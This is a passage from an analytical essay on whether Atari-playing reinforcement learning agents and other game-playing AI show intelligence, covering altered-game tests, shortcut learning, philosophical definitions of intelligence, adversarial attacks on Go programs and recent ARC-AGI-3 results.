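These falls are hard to compare, because an agent that starts with a low score can't fall far. A drop from 140 to 70 is larger than a drop from 40 to 20, but both halve the score. The SCoBots' small fall could mean that they cope better with change, or it could be partly due to their lower starting scores.

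The object-based agents coped with changes of colour, as expected, since their input leaves out most or all of it. They did not cope with most changes to how the game plays. This matters more, because it shows that picking out the objects in advance is not enough to make an agent adaptable.

In the human study, participants practised the normal game before playing the altered one. They improved on most of the games but did worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The preprint's only version, from May 2025, reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but its main text also gives the number as 134. If each person played one game and the 128 were spread evenly, there were only eight or nine players per game. That is enough to detect a large difference between people and agents, but not to measure people's improvement on any one game precisely.

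### Whether failure reveals a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents learn shortcuts instead of the intended task. In Pong, they can point to the shortcut, which is relying on the opponent's paddle, and to experiments that separate the paddle from the ball. For most of the other games, the only evidence is a lower score, which shows that something the agent relied on has changed, but not what it was or whether relying on it was a mistake.

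Suppose a Freeway agent waits whenever a car is close to the chicken's path. This rule is sensible in ordinary traffic because the car soon moves on. If the car stops there, the agent may wait for the rest of the game. The rule correctly responds to the danger from cars, but the agent had never needed to distinguish a parked car from a moving one.

An agent with much less skill could pass the same test. In normal Freeway, repeating one action scores 23.0, while a trained DQN scores 31.4. If the stopped cars are out of the way, a player who only presses "up" will do very well. So success in this variant is no evidence that an agent understands traffic. An agent could also fail because of a habit that helped it deal with traffic in the normal game.

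The agent may also have a sound strategy but fail to perceive the altered game correctly, an objection also raised about the invisible opponent in Pong. Cars in Freeway normally move from one frame to the next, so stopped cars give a DQN a set of frames unlike any in its training. It could then make poor moves even if it would have avoided the cars had it recognised them.

This objection is weaker for the object-based agents, which received the positions of the objects and still failed on most changes to gameplay. Trouble with the picture therefore can't be the only explanation. But a list in which every car has a speed of zero is also new to the network, so the problem could arise when the network uses the positions and speeds to choose an action.

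Recording the agents' moves would help distinguish these explanations. An agent that waits for parked cars should stop near them and advance freely elsewhere, while one with confused perception should hesitate or turn back even on an empty stretch of road. Researchers could also slow the cars down gradually. If the agent waited longer as the cars took longer to pass, it would probably be following a sensible rule that fails only when the cars stop completely.

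Even so, the claim that the agents have flexible strategies still fails, because an agent that waits forever behind a parked car has failed to adapt, whatever the cause. The failures are much better evidence about the limits of what the agents learned than about which cue they used.

### What people bring to a game

People who play Freeway already know that parked cars don't run anyone over, while the agents know only what the game has taught them. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge matters. They disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer tell what each one was for by looking at it. This made some kinds of knowledge useless, and the time people needed to finish the game rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

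The participants in the *HackAtari* study had another advantage, because the researchers told them what had changed. Fu and colleagues found that just telling a vision-language model to survive could change both how it played and its score. They stopped using games that run until the player has no lives left, partly because the scores depended so much on such instructions. The agents that Blüml and colleagues tested could not receive an explanation, so the explanation given to people may account for part of the gap between them.

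The agents also couldn't learn during the test because their weights stayed fixed, while people could notice after a few seconds that the cars weren't moving. An agent with a memory of earlier frames could in principle detect this too, but a DQN receives only four frames at a time.

These differences help explain why people did better, but the comparison is still useful. It tested whether agents that beat people at a game can also handle an easier version of it, and many couldn't. It doesn't show that agents learn less than people from the same experience, because their experience was different.

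The preprint's title, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, sounds broader than its experiments support. The experiments test whether agents adapt at once when a familiar task changes, which is one part of intelligent behaviour. They don't measure how quickly an agent learns something new, which is central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence.

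*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides alternative graphics that turn the characters in Atari games into plain coloured rectangles while keeping the rules the same. A further test could remove some of people's advantage by having them play the altered games with these graphics and no explanation, which would give them fewer clues. If they still kept a lead over agents trained on the same graphics, that would be stronger evidence that people and agents adapt differently.

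### Retraining an agent

An agent that scores nearly zero on an altered game can still have learned something useful for it. Farebrother and colleagues took DQNs trained on normal Space Invaders and trained them further on a version with moving shields. Over another 10 million frames, the DQNs' average score rose from 258.9 to 617.8. New DQNs trained on the altered game for the same number of frames scored only 203.6.

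The DQNs that had trained with dropout and ℓ2 regularisation did even better, at 701.8. In Freeway with faster traffic, they went from 5.8 to 20.2 in 10 million frames, while new DQNs scored 0.0. Farebrother and colleagues caution that the experienced Freeway DQN may mainly have tended to go up. That tendency alone would help, since the DQN would reach the far side of the road more often and find more rewards to learn from.

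The researchers also tried keeping only the early convolutional layers, which process the picture, and restarting the rest from random weights. This worked less well overall than keeping the whole network. In Freeway with faster traffic, a DQN trained this way still scored 0.0 after 10 million frames. The later layers must therefore have contained something that helped in the new version.

The original training helped the agent, but only after a lot more play. At sixty frames a second, 10 million frames is about 46 hours. The participants in the *HackAtari* study adapted with far less practice.

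### New versions of 45 games

*JAXtari*, formerly called JAXAtari, makes such tests much easier to run on a large scale. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games so that researchers can change almost any rule directly instead of altering a console's memory. Thousands of copies of the games can run at once on graphics processors. A PPO agent learning from screen images can train on 100 million steps in 32 minutes on average.

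PPO agents trained for 10 million steps on the normal versions of 15 games did worse on most of the altered versions, including some that were easier. In several games, changing how the characters looked was enough to lower performance. The results agree with the earlier preprint, but they are not an independent replication, since several of the same researchers worked on both studies. They also cover only one training method, with three training runs per game.

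Some changes do not test adaptability. In Beam Rider, a space shooting game, one variant punishes the player for shooting, and another hides the upper two thirds of the screen. An agent trained to shoot cannot know that shooting is now bad, and a person would also need to be told or find out by losing points. With most of the screen hidden, anyone might do worse. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that not every change is a meaningful test, and recommend reporting changes to the picture, the rules and the rewards separately.

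The formula for PC doesn't solve this problem, because it subtracts the score of random play but doesn't account for the best possible score in the altered game. If a much smaller paddle in Breakout halved even a perfect player's lead over random play, that player would get a PC of −0.5 despite adapting perfectly. An agent trained on the altered version, like the ones Farebrother and colleagues used, would provide a fairer standard, and training one in *JAXtari* takes little time.

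Agents may also fail on the rewritten games for reasons unrelated to their strategy. These games look and play much like the originals, and new agents learn them similarly. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that an agent trained in one version of the software can't simply be moved to another, because tiny differences in the programming can disrupt its play. A person might not notice such differences. An agent that fails after so small a change has probably been trained in a way that made it sensitive to details unrelated to any cue a person would call a shortcut.

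*JAXtari* could also show whether training on many variants at once makes agents more adaptable. Delfosse and colleagues suggest varying the rules and graphics throughout training, so that an agent can't depend on any one version. To test this, researchers would need to keep some kinds of change out of training entirely, since an agent that had practised with stopped cars would not have to adapt to them.

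NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes an argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that game-playing AI can collapse when the rules or graphics change even slightly. This fits many agents trained on a single game, but it is less convincing for the newest general-purpose models, since GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. That result doesn't show how such a model would cope with a fast Atari game. But unlike a DQN, the model can read an explanation of what has changed, so researchers could test it on the altered Atari games with and without the instructions that people received.

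## Whether quality of play is the right test of intelligence

Trained agents can play a game very well but fail when the game changes slightly. Whether their play is intelligent depends partly on the definition of intelligence, which people debated long before neural networks were trained on Atari games.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing saw no good reason to deny that a machine thinks if it can pass for a person well enough. People can't observe each other's thoughts either, but they normally assume that other people think.

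Turing also considered the objection that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person, and so fail the test. He accepted this, but replied that the objection is no concern when a machine passes. Failing the test therefore proves little about whether a machine thinks. An agent that steers a pinball by nudging the table would quickly be recognized as a machine, but that doesn't affect how well it plays.

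The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a test that does not depend on resembling a person. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting what something will do by assuming it has certain goals and beliefs and working out what would be rational given them. Anyone can predict that a good chess program will take an undefended queen without knowing its code. Dennett holds that if such predictions succeed reliably in many kinds of situation, nothing more is needed for the program to have goals and beliefs.

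By Dennett's standard, the PPO agents that Foley and colleagues tested in Breakout had the goal of keeping the ball in play but not the goal of making tunnels. If they aimed to keep the ball in play, we would expect them to return balls launched at new angles, and they mostly did. We would also expect agents that aimed to make tunnels to quickly finish a gap anywhere in the wall, but these agents did not. Reaching this conclusion doesn't require looking inside the network.

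A third approach judges an agent by the strategic value of its choices, meaning how much each one raises the expected long-run score under the rules. Suppose that from one position in Breakout, a shot to the left leads to a further 300 points on average and a shot to the centre leads to 260. The shot to the left is worth 40 points more, whatever the agent's own Q-values are. On this view, digging a tunnel in Breakout and nudging the table in pinball both count as intelligent play, however odd they look to a person. Even Lapuschkin and colleagues, who are wary of the pinball agent, call the nudging "a rational choice to exploit any game mechanism that is available" if only the score matters.

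However, strategic value is a property of the move, so a lucky shot can have as much strategic value as a planned one. To credit the agent, we need to show that it regularly finds valuable moves, including in situations where luck or habit would not produce them.

### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. Informally, they say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and programs. They rejected anything like an IQ score because it only places someone relative to a group, and the range of machines keeps changing. Human-normalised Atari scores have a similar weakness, since they depend on one tester.

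Legg and Hutter measure success by reward because you can't explain a task to a dog, or to most programs, but you can reward the behaviour you want. They acknowledge that the result mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to find out what the task is. The 2015 DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, but we can't tell from that how well it would have played if it had known what to do.

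The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

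Suppose ordinary Pong takes 10 bits to describe and a variant takes 12. (Real descriptions would be much longer, but only the difference affects the comparison.) Ordinary Pong then has four times the weight of the variant. A specialist scores 1.0 in ordinary Pong and 0.2 in the variant, while an all-rounder scores 0.9 in both. In units of the variant's weight, the specialist's total is 4 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 4.2 and the all-rounder's is 4 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 4.5, so the all-rounder is more intelligent.

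If the variant takes 14 bits instead, ordinary Pong has sixteen times the variant's weight. The specialist then scores 16.2 and the all-rounder 15.3, which reverses their order. This is awkward because the number of bits depends partly on the programming language used to describe the environments, and no language is uniquely correct.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring simple ones. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. You can agree that an intelligent agent copes with many situations and still doubt that the simplest should count most.

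Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore estimated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a very simple language, treated each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence suits a learning system better than a network that has finished training. Their agent can learn while it interacts with an environment, whereas a trained Breakout DQN has fixed weights and has mastered one game. But the same training method produced good players of many games, so it is much more plausible to attribute general ability to the method than to any one player.

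### What Samek meant by understanding

Wojciech Samek, one of the researchers who studied the Breakout and Video Pinball DQNs, made a stronger claim than their paper did. Fraunhofer HHI's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release, quotes Samek as saying that the agents "quite clearly 'understood' the concept of the games". SUTD's *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019) has a slightly different version, without the quotation marks around "understood". Those marks suggest that Samek was using the word loosely.

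Samek's reason was that the agents found an intelligent, targeted way to collect many points while taking few risks. The recordings support this claim about the strategic value of their play. If understanding a game also means knowing its rules well enough to handle an unusual situation, the Breakout DQN that never served a new ball did not understand the game. Samek and the other researchers cited that stall as a sign that the agent lacked understanding, so his remark makes most sense with the looser meaning of understanding.

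### A machine that looks up its answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that good behaviour is not enough to make a machine intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces that behaviour. He imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. It would pass Turing's test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking.

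Such a machine is easy to build for the original, deterministic Atari games, and Weng's program for Montezuma's Revenge came close to being one. Sticky actions make this much harder. If each decision either goes through or fails, 100 decisions, which take less than seven seconds of play, can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. Many histories lead to the same screen, so a table that combined them could be smaller, but a complete one would still soon become impractical.

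The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine, so a sufficiently varied test is still good evidence of intelligence. A Breakout DQN has about 1.7 million weights, far too few to store a separate answer for every possible screen, so it must treat many screens alike, though it may do so crudely.

Block was arguing about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be conceivable. If you agree with him that it isn't intelligent, you can't define intelligence as good behaviour. You can still use behaviour to test for intelligence, as long as the test is varied enough to rule out a stored list.

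### How people caught Clever Hans

Lapuschkin and colleagues make the more practical objection that a high score doesn't show whether a system uses a valid strategy or a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer. They therefore want to examine how the system reaches its decisions, and suggest that explanations such as heatmaps could complement Turing's test or even serve as a practical alternative to it.

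Hans, the horse Lapuschkin and colleagues use as their example, gave the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, according to Fraunhofer HHI. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed him by testing his behaviour under different conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner. Similarly, Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that their classifier relied on a source tag by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car. The objection is therefore a good one against scores on familiar material, but weak against behavioural tests in general.

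Another of their examples better shows why inspection is useful. They had trained a neural network to classify photographs, which they padded at the edges to make them square. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and noticed it only after SpRAy, their method for grouping heatmaps, had sorted them. They then found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. Anyone could have run that test before the inspection, but nobody had a reason to think of it.

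### Tunnels, walls and Frostbite

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) disputed the claim that DeepMind's Breakout agent had realised that tunnelling was the best technique. He argued that the agent doesn't really understand what a tunnel or a wall is, and has only learned what to do in particular situations. As evidence, he cited tests in which agents failed after small changes to a game.

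Those tests came from Kansky and colleagues, who used a briefly trained A3C agent and never moved a tunnel. Later experiments on PPO and A2C agents fit Marcus's view much more closely. None of them tested a DQN, the kind of agent Marcus was discussing, with a tunnel in a new place, so his claim about that agent is plausible but rests on evidence from related agents.

The verdict of "no understanding" also leaves out the possibility of partial understanding. A person who understands tunnels can recognise one anywhere, expects a burst of points when it opens, knows why the points come, and can say when digging isn't worthwhile. The 2015 DQN's value estimates rose just before the ball broke through, so it had something like the expectation of points, at least for tunnels in the usual place. It would be safer to conclude only that the network had no general concept of a tunnel.

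In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) concentrated on how agents learn. Their main example was Frostbite, a game about building igloos. The DQN had trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, while the human tester had practised for about two hours. Even so, the DQN reached only about 6 per cent on the human-normalised scale.

Part of the difference comes from what people already know, such as that ice floats and that falling into cold water is bad. Later Atari agents also learned faster. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which plans ahead using a model of the game that it learns as it plays. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 games was 109 per cent of the human reference.

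Lake and colleagues also asked what would happen if the goal changed. A person who has learned Frostbite can try to finish with the lowest possible score, get as close as possible to 100 points without going over, or keep level with a friend. A DQN would need more training to do any of these.

This is arguably unfair to a DQN, which has no way to receive an instruction, but the failure also has a deeper cause. A Q-value combines what will happen after a move with how many points that is worth, and the network stores only the combined number. Suppose jumping left leads to 10 points and jumping right leads to 200. A player who knows this can choose left when the aim is to stay below 100. A DQN has learned only that right is better, so when the goal changes it has no separate knowledge of the consequences to guide its choice. Agents like EfficientZero do learn to predict consequences, but mainly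 those that matter for the original reward.

### Skill and the speed of learning it

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that even excellent play in many games would not be enough to show intelligence. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that skill is then little evidence of its ability to handle something new. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from that experience.

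By this standard, two agents that make the same moves in every situation can differ in intelligence if one needed two hours of practice and the other needed 900. To tell them apart, Chollet needs to know their training history but, unlike Block, not how they work inside.

Someone who favours judging intelligence by behaviour can accept most of this, because learning is behaviour too: you can watch an agent from its first move and count how many moves it needs to learn. Chollet's main disagreement with Legg and Hutter is over prior knowledge. An agent whose designers built in the right answers gets full credit under Legg and Hutter's formula, as long as it collects the rewards. Chollet would subtract the designers' contribution, although it is hard to say how much knowledge a network contains before it starts a task.

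### Who deserves the credit

A network can have an ability even if that ability came from the design of its training. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that all the intelligence behind the DQN's tunnel in Breakout might lie in that design. By the same reasoning, people would deserve credit for almost nothing, since evolution and teachers shaped how they learn. The designers also didn't know in advance which strategies the DQN would find.

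The objection is much stronger when designers build their knowledge of a particular task into a system. The Decoder reports a case from ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small games whose rules players must discover. With software that people had written for one known game, the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Testing a system on a task that its designers did not know about beforehand can therefore show how much of its performance came from them.

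François Chollet, who co-founded the organisation behind the test, makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software that was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use.

### Two Pong agents with the same score

Imagine two agents that both beat Pong's built-in opponent 21 to 0. The first moves its paddle to the height of the ball. The second moves its paddle to the height of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball up and down, a shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in real agents. Both have learned the same shot that the opponent can't return. These are the results you would expect from different tests:

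| Test | Agent that follows the ball | Agent that follows the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | Wins 21 to 0 | Wins 21 to 0 |
| Sticky actions | Recovers from slips | Recovers from slips |
| Opponent stands still after each shot | Still returns the ball | Misses steep shots |
| Opponent wanders at random after each shot | Still returns the ball | Misses most shots |
| Ball is invisible | Misses most shots | Still returns the ball |

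The score doesn't distinguish the two agents. Sticky actions don't either, because both agents watch the screen and correct their mistakes. Measuring ordinary games very closely might tell them apart. The opponent's paddle lags slightly behind the ball, so the second agent's paddle should lag too. If the ball moves 2 pixels up or down per frame and the lag is two frames, the second agent's paddle will be 4 pixels off. The paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre, so it still hits the ball and the error doesn't affect the score.

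All three altered games clearly separate the agents, but the last one favours the agent that uses the shortcut of following the opponent. When the ball disappears from the screen, the program still tracks its position and moves the opponent accordingly. The agent with the shortcut can therefore keep playing, while the other agent, like most people, wouldn't know where to move the paddle. So altered games don't show on their own which agent is better. To prefer the agent that follows the ball, you have to think that changes to the opponent matter more than changes to the ball. There are good reasons to think so, since Pong is about returning a ball and players often face new opponents.

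Looking inside an agent can suggest which test to run. If a game has 20 features that an agent might use, there are 190 pairs of features that could be standing in for each other, and few researchers would test them all. In the real case, a readable decision tree pointed to the opponent's paddle. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help explain a low score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the scores did not show why. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through 160 replays together with the models' notes on their own reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explains that the models often mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5, for example, took a game about key combinations for Breakout.

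Inspection can also reveal rare faults that testing could miss. An agent that fails in 3 per cent of games has about a 5 per cent chance of playing 100 games without failing. To be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, you would need about 30,000 games without a failure, and those games would have to include the kind of situation that causes it. If the agent's rules are readable, you might find the faulty rule in an afternoon, but you would still have to run the agent to confirm the fault, because a readable copy can differ from the network it is meant to explain.

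### A dispute about range

Most of these critics use behaviour as evidence. Marcus points to altered games, Lake and colleagues to new goals, and Chollet to the speed of learning. Lapuschkin and colleagues prefer heatmaps, but they confirmed their clearest case by changing a picture. All of these critics object to judging an agent by its score in the game it was trained on. Legg and Hutter would agree, because their measure of intelligence adds up an agent's performance across many environments, and that game is only one of them.

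So the practical dispute is mostly about how wide a range of behaviour should count and how much weight to give each part. No experiment can settle the weights. The two agents are equally good if you care only about points in ordinary Pong, but not if you want a player that can face new opponents. A claim that an agent is intelligent is much easier to check when it states the range it covers, such as "returns the ball from any angle against any opponent".

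Block's objection still stands, because his machine would behave properly across any range you chose. Chollet's can stand too, if you look only at finished agents and ignore how they learned. But you don't need either objection to judge the real Atari agents, because ordinary behavioural tests were enough to find their limits.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A wide range is hard to test even within one game. In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, plays far better than any person. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before it plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

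These adversaries could place stones or pass like any other player. During training they could also query KataGo's network on any position, though they had no access to its weights. KataGo stayed fixed while they learned from games against it.

The first adversary made KataGo's network pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was trained to use. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against the network without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

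The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the threat in time. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the protected version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Against the unprotected version, it still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

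Yet amateurs can beat both adversaries, even though the adversaries beat KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No single ranking can therefore put all four in order. Wang and colleagues also found that the second attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and that human experts could learn to carry it out.

KataGo can outplay professionals in an enormous variety of positions that it has never seen, so concluding that it never understood Go seems too strong. The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody can train a program on huge numbers of games against a person whose memory is wiped after each one, and a professional who lost a ring of stones this way would be more careful next time. But the result does refute the idea that superhuman play on average guarantees sensible play everywhere. KataGo also made this mistake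 despite looking ahead, so a DQN's lack of planning may not be enough to explain its failures.

The weakness was hard to repair. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the ring positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variants of the ring attack. The programs had learned to avoid particular traps without learning a general defence, much as Breakout agents learned to use particular gaps.

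### Where interactive tests stand

ARC-AGI-3 puts much of Chollet's argument into practice, because its scores depend on how few actions a player needs to master an unfamiliar game. When the test appeared in March 2026, its makers planned to stop a program after about five times as many actions as a person needs. If a person needs 50 actions for a level, the program gets 250, or about 17 seconds of play at a DQN's fifteen decisions a second. A DQN trained from scratch would run out of actions before it learned anything useful.

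The leading general-purpose models scored below 1 per cent in March, and by November several were close to the maximum. Their scores still depend heavily on the software, because the standard version keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the developers' own versions also preserve its reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the December figures for the two newest models in this table, and the GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize:

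| Model | Standard software | Developer's software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result with the standard software, 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's general results page lists its score as 97.72 per cent, which must come from a different set-up.

The higher scores seem the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

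GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could solve the games. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, which the test used for scoring at its launch, but the result still counters the old complaint that game-playing AI needs vastly more practice than people do. However, the model had already learned from a great deal of human knowledge, so Chollet's question about prior knowledge remains open.

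ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. A DQN lacks this kind of knowledge, which a player can use to pursue a new goal. The written rules don't prove that the model used them to choose its moves, but a player that had misunderstood the games would have struggled to finish them in so few actions.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards general ability but says it is not claiming the model has reached artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations outside a test. A player with a perfect score on them could still have weaknesses like KataGo's, which appeared only when an opponent searched for them. According to Faisal, the organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a player to come up with new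 ideas as well as discover existing rules.
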